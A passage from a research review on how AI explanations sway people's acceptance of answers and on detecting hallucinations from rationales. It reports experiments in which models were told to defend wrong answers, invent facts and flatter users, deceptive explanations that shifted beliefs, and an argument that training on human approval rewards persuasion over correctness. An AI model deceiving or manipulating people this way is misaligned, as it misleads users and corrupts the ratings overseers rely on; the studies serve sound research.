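These figures don't support two claims in Palod and colleagues' abstract: that chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers regardless of correctness, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right from wrong. People who saw a chain of thought accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more right ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as wide as it was for people who saw a two-sided explanation. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points, and it raised acceptance of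 right answers by about 14.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust", which the paper's title refers to, as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Every kind of explanation helped by this measure too. False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% among those who also saw an explanation.

These results rest on about 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each condition, and the main text reports no significance tests. If we treat every judgement as independent, the increases in acceptance of right answers with a chain of thought or a one-sided explanation are just significant at the 5% level, while none of the changes for wrong answers is close to significant. Treating the judgements as independent tends to overstate significance, because each person made eight of them.

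Two-sided explanations are still promising, because people who read them accepted wrong answers least often. But the arguments against an answer may not be very informative. In the published example, R1 solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes a person could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. A model could write a list like this about almost any answer. Such a list may simply make readers more cautious, which would also explain why people accepted fewer right answers with a two-sided explanation than with a one-sided one.

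Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants agreed for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. The model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the question and R1's answer, and nothing about how R1 reached it. One would expect almost the opposite result if participants could recognise a faithful account.

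Participants' feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive AI explanations were meant to be. The 320 participants read a few facts about a student or an adult, then predicted whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants learned the right answer after every prediction.

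Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but the increase was significant only for the neutral version. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. That would explain why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate, even though the AI was right roughly 70% of the time.

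In all three experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI answer. In Kim's and Palod's experiments, the increase was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, which is some help to the reader. In Marusich's experiment, it was at least as large for wrong answers.

### Arguments for false claims

Researchers can test how convincing a model's errors could be by telling it to defend a wrong answer. This differs from ordinary use, in which a model explains an answer it has picked as likely. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that explanations written to defend wrong answers made them look right, both to people and to other language models acting as judges. The models often reframed the question to fit the wrong answer, or mentioned only details that favoured it. The human ratings are weak evidence, because the raters agreed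 poorly with one another, and the AI judges' ratings did not correlate significantly with theirs.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 589 people. Each rated 20 statements, either trivia or news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave feedback, and participants could revise their ratings. One group saw only a "true" or "false" label, and another saw an explanation. In both groups, some of the feedback was honest and some deceptive.

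Deceptive explanations made people believe false headlines more, and true headlines less, than deceptive labels did. The AI's verdict is equally wrong in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, but this may be partly because honest feedback often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves less room for change.

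Danry and colleagues distinguish logically valid explanations, which support their conclusions if their claims are true, from invalid ones, which only seem to. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change because two of the processes involved supposedly release carbon monoxide. Vaccine production does use both processes, and the reasoning from the supposed emissions to the climate is easy to follow, so a reader who wants to object has to know that the emissions are not significant.

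Participants found explanations less credible when they were invalid, meaning the reason didn't support the conclusion, and this weakened the deception. People are evidently much less able to notice a false reason when it does support the conclusion. Neither a habit of reflective thinking nor participants' level of trust in AI reliably protected them.

### Certainty, format and length

How confident a rationale sounds also affects whether people accept the answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. Some rationales ended with a statement that the model was very certain of its reasoning, some with a statement that it was hesitant, and some with neither. These statements gave no information about the subject, but people accepted 96% of the answers with the certain ending, 91% of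 those with no added statement and 84% of those with the hesitant ending.

It made no detectable difference whether participants saw the rationale at once, after a delay, or only after clicking a button. With only about 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

If people judge an answer partly by how certain it sounds, a model's wording should reflect how likely its answer is to be right, but it usually doesn't. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, about three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimate its accuracy.

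Longer explanations may also be more convincing. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favour long, detailed explanations, and a participant in their preliminary study said that more explanation from ChatGPT would justify relying on it more. In their main experiment, adding an explanation turned a one-line answer into a paragraph of up to 180 words, so part of the explanation's effect could come from length alone.

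For the exam problems, some participants saw R1's full chain of thought and others saw a summary of at most about 250 words, which allows a rough comparison of longer and shorter explanations. People who saw the full version accepted more right answers (75% compared with 66%) and slightly more wrong ones (54% compared with 51%). Both differences could be due to chance, and summaries leave out content as well as words. To test the effect of length alone, a researcher would have to add words that contribute nothing, much as Weisberg and colleagues did with explanations in psychology.

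### When readers can check the steps

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI explanations can help. It describes an experiment in which explanations greatly increased accuracy, although its title refers to explanations that increase confidence without increasing accuracy.

The explanations that failed to help were for visual puzzles, in which a person chooses the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of shapes that follows a rule. In one experiment, 27 students chose a piece, saw the AI's choice, and then saw either an explanation in words or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's choice and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the AI's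 choice (from 3.7 to 3.6) and rose to 3.8 after the explanation.

In another experiment with these puzzles, groups of 20 students each saw a different kind of support. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students who read explanations accepted 84% of the right choices but corrected only 16% of the wrong ones. Students who instead saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 38%. Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, but they report in the discussion that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant.

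In the remaining experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions give a short argument and ask, for example, what follows from it. The AI again got six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's choice | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
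| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With AI explanations, students accepted more of the AI's right choices and corrected more of its wrong ones, so their accuracy exceeded the AI's own 60%. If the explanations had only persuaded students to agree with the AI, students would have corrected a smaller share of its wrong choices. The probabilities did not help this time, probably because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong option.

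The result is impressive, but each group had only 20 students, and the recovery result depends on how the AI explained its four wrong choices. If those explanations had obvious flaws, other errors might be much harder to catch. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery. One is probably a mistake, so it is unclear how strongly the tests support the improvement in recovery.

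Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with the LSAT and not with the puzzles because an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. Another possibility is that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. An LSAT question contains all the facts the reader needs, so a careful reader can look back and see if the AI's argument relies on something the passage doesn't state.

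Several other results fit this idea. People rejected the answer about Brazil more often when the population figures in its explanation contradicted it, since anyone can compare 213 with 430. They were also less likely to believe explanations with invalid logic. By contrast, even a perfect reader could not have detected an error from the explanations in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. For example, a student who has never failed a class and studies several hours a week will probably pass. If this student fails, the reasons were still true and the prediction was still sensible.

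Other results fit less well. People can in principle check an explanation of a visual puzzle, because everything needed to solve the puzzle is on the screen. Some people who judged the exam problems also seem to have benefited from explanations they could hardly check. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 59% of the time if they saw its chain of thought, compared with 47% if they saw only the answer. Perhaps even a novice can tell when a chain of thought is going badly, for example because it keeps changing direction. None of these experiments varied how checkable an explanation was while keeping everything else the same.

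Checking an explanation can also mislead readers, because a right answer can come with a bad reason. Sun and colleagues deliberately put flaws in the rationales for some answers. In their example, the answer correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the rationale places the city in California. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. If the other answers with flawed rationales were also right, as the example suggests, the people who noticed a flaw and rejected the answer ended up wrong. Participants said that contradictions between rationale and answer especially damaged their trust.

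### Training on human approval

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which may make the models' errors more convincing. Earlier evidence indicated that raters prefer confident answers, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that they also prefer answers that come with reasons. Participants rated how actionable each response was. Wrong answers without sources averaged 2.9 out of 7 when Theta gave no explanation and 5.3 when it gave one. Kim and colleagues think that such preferences are probably why chatbots explain their answers without being asked.

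The figures from Palod and colleagues can illustrate how strong this incentive might be. Suppose that their participants were rating answers for training, and that a model earned a point whenever someone judged its answer correct. If half its answers were right and it gave no explanations, it would earn a point for 57.3% of them. Adding a one-sided explanation to every answer would raise this to 66.0%, a gain of 8.7 percentage points, without making any answer more accurate. If the model instead raised its share of right answers from 50% to 60% and still gave no explanations, it would gain only

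0.10 × (60.4 − 54.2) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

People who can't solve a problem accept wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, so a model trained on their ratings gets little extra reward for being right. It would learn to argue persuasively before it learned to solve the problems. The example exaggerates the danger, since developers can hire experts or, when there is a known solution, grade answers automatically. The example applies best to questions that raters can't check.

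Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human approval made their one-sided explanations so satisfying, but their experiment wasn't designed to test that. A direct test would compare how many wrong answers people accept from the same model before and after it is trained this way.

### Models that argue back

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a doubtful reader can challenge the model and the model can defend its answer with further reasons. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up.

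In the third experiment, with 420 students, the first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the right answer all four times with some students and for the wrong answer all four times with the others. In the last conversation, it argued for the wrong answer with both groups, on a question that the student had answered correctly. The students' average confidence in those correct answers was 95%.

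| Assistant's track record | Students persuaded, with feedback | Students persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation became wary of an assistant that had misled them, but students who received no feedback had little idea whether their assistant was good or bad. Without feedback, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been nearly sure of on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong every time, compared with 38% when the assistant had a good record. That difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people trust a bad assistant more than a good one. In an earlier experiment with questions that participants were unsure about, the assistant persuaded about 90% of those without feedback, whatever its track record.

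Some students received only a one-line hint that named the answer and gave no reason. Across all conditions, 17% of them eventually switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing an answer with and without a rationale. But in a conversation the assistant could also respond to objections and flatter the student, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

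The same experiment contains evidence that discussion helps people recognise the truth. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. So the reasons given in conversation made students more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was much larger for right ones. Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the advantage for right answers was not clear in the first conversation, where the figures were 65% and 59%.

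Defending a falsehood may be easier for a language model than for a person. In a fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, and human advisers did so 65% of the time. In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded in 65% of cases when they argued for the right answer but only 33% when they argued for the wrong one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller gap would be worrying if real, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant.

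GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which may have made them more convincing. But in the experiments with GPT-4.5, conversations with more messages were not more persuasive, and in one experiment they were slightly less so. This may be because people who resisted the argument exchanged more messages.

Unlike the assistants in these experiments, an ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend a wrong answer and may back down when a user objects. Even the instructed assistants sometimes backed down, and Jones and colleagues dropped the six questions on which this happened most often before running the fourth experiment. The percentages therefore measure how well a model can defend an error when instructed to, and provide little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots do so. The rules also barred participants from looking anything up, so they had to rely on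 the conversation alone.

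## Detecting errors by checking whether the rationale holds together

One explanation in the experiment by Kim and colleagues included population figures that contradicted its claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. If the figures had been 300 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, they would have matched the claim. Asking the model again might have produced a different figure, and the disagreement would have been a warning. If the model gave 300 million every time, only an outside source such as a census could expose the error.

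The example involves three checks: whether a rationale supports its answer, whether several rationales for the same question agree, and whether the claims in a rationale are true. Researchers have automated all three.

### Sampling the answer

The usual rival to these checks is semantic entropy, the 2024 method of Farquhar and colleagues, which ignores rationales. It samples ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. With *p* for the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

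*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 bits. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit.

High entropy suggests a guess. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does, the model gave it a different function each time, from regulating cell movement to controlling how chromosomes exchange material. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. (Answer length, which costs nothing to measure, reached 0.67 to 0.69 in the tests on Llama and Mistral described earlier.)

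The grouping can separate answers that agree. When a question concerned a British television service launched on 1 October 1998, some of the model's answers gave the full date and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups, so a correct answer looked like a guess.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. The same procedure could test the claims in a rationale one at a time, but it would flag only those that change from sample to sample.

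### One answer, five reasons

A model can give the same answer every time and a different reason every time. Let *Q* be the question, *R* the rationale and *A* the answer. The total uncertainty about a reply is

*H*(*R*, *A* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) + *H*(*R* | *A*, *Q*).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer, which semantic entropy estimates. The second is the uncertainty about the rationale once the answer is fixed.

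Suppose a model says in five samples that a little-known engineer was born in Chicago, but gives a different rationale each time: her father taught at a university there, her parents had just fled a war abroad, they had moved there to open a bakery, they had followed a job on the railway, and her family had lived in the city for generations. The answer entropy is 0, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal a problem. The rationales all differ, so the rationale entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, the maximum for five samples.

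This spread might be a sign that the model guessed. It may have picked Chicago because of a loose association and then made up a family history to go with it. Nothing constrains the details of an invented history, so they change from sample to sample. A model that had learned the engineer's life story would probably give the same details each time.

But true answers can have high rationale entropy too. Asked whether the Earth is round, a model might cite the Earth's shadow on the Moon in one reply, and in others ships that disappear hull first, time zones, satellite photographs or voyages around the world. The entropy is again 2.3 bits. But these reasons can all be true together, while the engineer's parents can't have just arrived from abroad and also come from an old Chicago family. A detector should therefore look for contradictions rather than variety. Even then, it would miss invented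 reasons that are compatible with each other, and a false reason that the model repeats every time.

### RACE

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of this kind for reasoning models. In the paper's example, three of a small model's four answers to a question mention New York City, but the chains of thought behind them differ and contain unsupported claims.

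Their method, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), compares a model's main reply with five more sampled from the same model. Chains of thought are long and full of abandoned ideas, so a separately trained model first condenses each one to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores, and a higher total makes the main answer more suspect. The last column of the table shows how well each score alone detected errors, averaged over five models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

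| Score | What raises it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | Sampled rationales contradict steps of the main one | 0.77 |
| Answer uncertainty | Sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.76 |
| Reasoning–answer alignment | The main rationale predicts the sampled answers poorly | 0.69 |
| Internal coherence | The full chain of thought names many things that the condensed version leaves out | 0.55 |
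| All four together | | 0.79 |

To measure reasoning consistency, a classifier estimates the probability that each sampled rationale contradicts each step of the main one. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight. Answer uncertainty comes from SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also accounts for how similar the answers within a group are.

The theory behind the scores is looser than it looks. Wang and colleagues write the total uncertainty as

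*H*(*R* | *Q*) + *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *I*(*R*, *A* | *Q*),

which equals the sum in the previous formula. Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the answer. They interpret it as how strongly the reasoning supports the answer. In the Chicago example, however, it is zero no matter how good the reasons are, because the answer never varies and there is no uncertainty to reduce. The four scores are sensible rules of thumb, not estimates of the terms in the formula.

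Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions with six reasoning models, the largest being DeepSeek-R1. RACE beat every rival method in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was QwQ-32B on the SQuAD questions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 and RACE had 0.77. On average, RACE's AUROC was 0.037 higher than that of SINdex, which uses only the answers. The average gain was largest, at 0.056, on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

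The gain may not come from catching answers with unstable reasons. The model that condenses a chain of thought also receives the final answer and picks out the steps that lead to it. If two samples end in different answers, their condensed rationales will probably contradict each other for that reason alone, so reasoning consistency partly measures disagreement among answers. A cleaner test would use only questions where all the samples give the same answer, as in the Chicago example, but the main results pool all questions.

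Condensing the reasoning seems to be essential. When Wang and colleagues compared full chains of thought instead, the AUROC on HotpotQA fell to an average of 0.62 for the same five models, and adding this score to SINdex usually made SINdex worse. Unlike a probe, RACE needs no access to the activations of the model it checks. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, RACE increased the average time per reply from 31 seconds to 46.

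The evaluation grades only final answers, so if RACE flags a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is bad, that counts as a mistake, even though a user might find the warning useful.

### Averaging over several explanations

A single chain of reasoning can make even a wrong answer look nearly certain, as Fu and colleagues found. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, address this by averaging over several explanations. For a multiple-choice question *q*, their method samples five explanations *e*₁ to *e*₅. The model then judges how well each explanation follows from the question, which gives a number *ρ* between 0 and 1. The confidence in an answer *a* is

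Σ *w*ₙ × P(*a* given *q* and *e*ₙ), with *w*ₙ = *ρ*ₙ / (*ρ*₁ + … + *ρ*₅).

The weights are there to discount explanations like "the answer is always (a)", which would make the model sure of its answer but has nothing to do with the question. Suppose, with three explanations for simplicity, that two argue for B and one for C, and that each gives 99% to its own answer and 1% to the other. If their *ρ* values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the weights are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the confidence in B is

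0.45 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 ≈ 0.55.

With equal weights it would be 0.66. Either figure is more informative than the 99% that a single run would show.

Across five question sets, including law and medicine, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. The best alternative, which counts how many sampled chains of thought end in the same answer, reached 0.80, and having the model state its confidence reached 0.67. The advantage nearly disappeared with GPT-3.5 (0.80 compared with 0.79), and the method did slightly worse than the best alternatives on common-sense and physics questions.

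Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over the explanations, and little from judging each one. When Becker and Soatto weighted all of GPT-3.5's explanations equally, the average AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.811 when they weighted the explanations according to those judgements.

They also had GPT-3.5 explain both right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The probabilities the model gave the two kinds of explanation overlapped heavily, so the fluency of an explanation would reveal little about whether the answer was right. The *ρ* values separated the two kinds somewhat better, because some explanations for wrong answers had unusually low values.

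### Rationales that fit their answers but are false

Checking whether a rationale supports its answer catches few errors if nearly all rationales support their answers. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) compared this check with checking whether the rationale is true. They gave early models, including InstructGPT, short passages with questions. In the simplest set, a passage might contain "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student" among similar sentences, followed by the question "Who hangs out with a student?"

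When InstructGPT answered first and then explained, 55% of its answers on this set were correct. Its explanations supported the answer 95% of the time, but only 52% were true to the passage. Whether the explanation was true to the passage correctly indicated whether the answer was right in 90% of cases. Whether it supported the answer did so in only 57%, barely more than the 55% that would come from accepting every answer.

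The result depends on whether the model explains before or after it answers. When InstructGPT explained first, the truth of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer in 67% of cases, and the explanation's support for the answer matched correctness in 69%, so the two checks did about equally well. Truth was the better guide in eight of the ten combinations of model, question set and order that Ye and Durrett compared.

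An explanation can also contain a falsehood that is easy to check here but would be hard to notice in ordinary use. One question asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT's explanation named the right series but said it had 64 chapters, which is the passage's figure for a different series. The answer "64" follows logically from this explanation.

Ye and Durrett adjusted InstructGPT's answers using automatic estimates of whether its explanations were reliable, and this improved its results on all three sets of questions. But the questions came with passages containing the facts that the explanations had to match, so a program could look for them there. An explanation of why a company failed or a medicine works comes with no such passage. For the simple puzzles, the true explanation is exactly the two sentences that determine the answer, so checking it is almost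 the same as checking the answer.

Comparing several rationales for the same claim also failed to detect errors in one study. In *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bhatt (2026) had a model write several rationales for why a claim was true and measured how much their wording overlapped. The overlap did not distinguish hallucinations from facts. Bhatt suggests that a model asked to explain a false claim treats it as true, and so writes a coherent defence of it each time.

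Bhatt's experiment comes closer than RACE's to isolating the term *H*(*R* | *A*, *Q*), because it keeps the claim fixed while the rationales vary. Its null result is a serious objection to the idea that a model is guessing if it gives five different reasons. But the result comes from only 200 examples, and Bhatt gives no separate AUROC for the overlap, so its exact performance is unknown. A model that has to defend a claim may also behave differently from one that reasons its way to an answer.

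The measure, Jaccard similarity, is also crude. It is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "The drug lowers blood pressure" contradict each other but share four of six words, a similarity of 0.67. "It makes the arteries narrower" could explain the first sentence but shares only "the" with it, a similarity of 0.11. A study that kept Bhatt's design but used a contradiction classifier like RACE's would be a much fairer test.

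### How reasoning hides the signs of error

Asking a model for its reasoning provides something to check, but it can also weaken other signs of error. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with multiple-choice questions. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Across two models and three sets of questions, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

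Some of the decline may have occurred because reasoning removed the errors that were easiest to detect. It eliminated about three quarters of Llama's mistakes on the science questions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave its wrong answers low probabilities without reasoning and high ones with it.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors with four models, four sets of tasks, three styles of reasoning prompt and two ways of grading. Reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, the AUROC would fall in about half of them, so the effect is much less uniform than the paper's title suggests. The count also doesn't distinguish tiny declines from large ones.

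Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on agreement among samples are more robust, but the evidence is mixed. EigenScore, which measures how far sampled answers spread out in the model's activations, got worse in 48 of 96 combinations. A version of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions among samples got worse in 56, and a simple measure of the text's probability got worse in 64.

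One of their examples is a question about Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, the model gave a wrong answer and said it was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another, which hinted at the error. The rationale made the error harder to detect but gave no reason to believe the answer, since the model had apparently consulted nothing.

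These findings are not a reason to stop models from reasoning. Someone who uses Llama for science questions is better off if 2% of its answers are wrong and the errors are hard to spot than if 10% are wrong and the errors are easier to spot, unless a reliable detector could catch most of the 10%.

### Errors that stay the same

If a model gives the same false answer with the same false reason every time, no measure of agreement can distinguish its samples from those of a model that has learned the truth. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* argues that a single reply can also have low entropy and high confidence and still be invalid as an explanation, because statistical regularity doesn't justify a claim about an unobserved cause.

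Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separated stable errors from unstable ones by varying the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling multiple-choice options. On a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version of the model always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

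Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, but shuffling the options changed Llama 2's answers to 61% of the questions and Llama 3's to 31%. Errors on Med-HALT were often unstable, while most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one would expect of questions about popular myths.

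Ganesh and colleagues then asked what four simple detectors respond to. They averaged each detector's scores across 16 models on each of three benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of them, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, no detector separated right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", which is a little too strong given the six significant results. Averages over 16 models also don't show how well a detector works on a single answer. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the argument about stable errors is right.

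In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur. They used agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence, and counted an error as high-confidence if it had more agreement than the model's right answers had on average. The table shows the results for two sets of factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: wrong answers | Share of these with high agreement | Natural Questions: wrong answers | Share of these with high agreement |
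|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 39.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 61.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 49.2% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 17.1% | 68.1% | 16.3% |

On TriviaQA, the larger of the two Llama models made far fewer errors, but only because unstable errors fell from 23% of all answers to about 8%. Stable errors rose from 5.8% to 9.2%. If this held in general, sampling would become less useful as models improve. In the Qwen models, however, stable errors fell with size on both sets.

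The percentages depend on how confidence is measured. For Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, 32% of errors were high-confidence when measured by the probability of the answer, and 53% when measured by agreement. For Mistral, 92% were high-confidence by the model's stated confidence. Some stable "errors" could also be mistakes in the answer key, because a model that kept giving the right answer would then appear to be repeating an error. In further tests, Xu and colleagues told models to decline questions they couldn't answer and asked them to reconsider their replies. The models declined less often on high-confidence errors than on other errors, and tended to reaffirm them.

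A model can also be certain and wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts. They then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a request from a child with a big school project, and looked at those the model now got wrong. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the safeguards they tried, withholding answers when sampled answers disagreed left the most errors in place.

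The same questions tended to cause high-certainty errors in both settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, these errors overlapped by 27%, when chance would give less than 4%. The 10% to 40% range doesn't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to induce errors and the count leaves out questions the model never knew the answer to. Asking the question plainly would also easily expose these errors, since by design the model answers the plain version correctly. Rewording a question can therefore reveal errors that repeating it can't, much as reversing a question exposed Gemini's contradictory arguments about the river and the salt flat.

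Both of these studies measured answers but not rationales, so it is unknown whether a model that always gives the same wrong answer also gives the same reason for it. Checking rationales as well as answers could help most in such cases.

### Checking against the world

Checking whether a reply is true requires knowledge from outside it. The easiest source is another model acting as a judge. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge scientific explanations that sound right but contain an error. They took 1,001 well-rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had a model alter each one by negating a statement or replacing a term. In one answer about ageing, "your DNA" became "your RNA", so that errors in copying RNA seemed to explain why cells go wrong. People checked that each altered answer was coherent but false.

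When GPT-4o saw one answer at a time, it judged 67% correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false answers it caught with the share of answers it flagged that were false, was also 0.67. When it saw the original and altered answers side by side, its F1 score fell to 0.53 and its accuracy fell to 60%. The two tasks differ in form, so the F1 scores may not be strictly comparable. Gemma 3 12B did better with two answers, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

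Judges that detected an error often failed to locate it. GPT-4o located the replaced term in 47% of cases and supplied the correct one in 28%. When the open models chose the wrong location, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error, and many were prominent scientific terms. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Gemma 3 27B's F1 score on single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.64 with worked examples and reasoning.

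These models are old, and the strongest current ones may do much better. People planted the errors in the text, whereas a model's own false explanation may be wrong from beginning to end. Even so, *ReFACT* is closer than most benchmarks to the problem of mechanistic rationales, because its altered passages explain how something works.

Retrieval gives the judge something to compare a claim with. FActScore, which Wang, Preiß and colleagues mention as an earlier method, splits a text into single statements and scores each one against documents that a search returns. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models access to Wikipedia passages, the models made fewer errors overall, but some stable errors became unstable because different wordings of the same question retrieved different documents, which changed the answers.

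Causal claims are harder to check than single facts. For example, a program that splits the false explanation "the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean" into statements would find good evidence that the sky is blue and that the ocean is blue, and might pass the whole explanation. The error is in the causal link, so the program would have to search for evidence about that link, or for another cause, such as the scattering of sunlight by air. Apparently nobody has tested a retrieval system specifically on the causal links in models' rationales.
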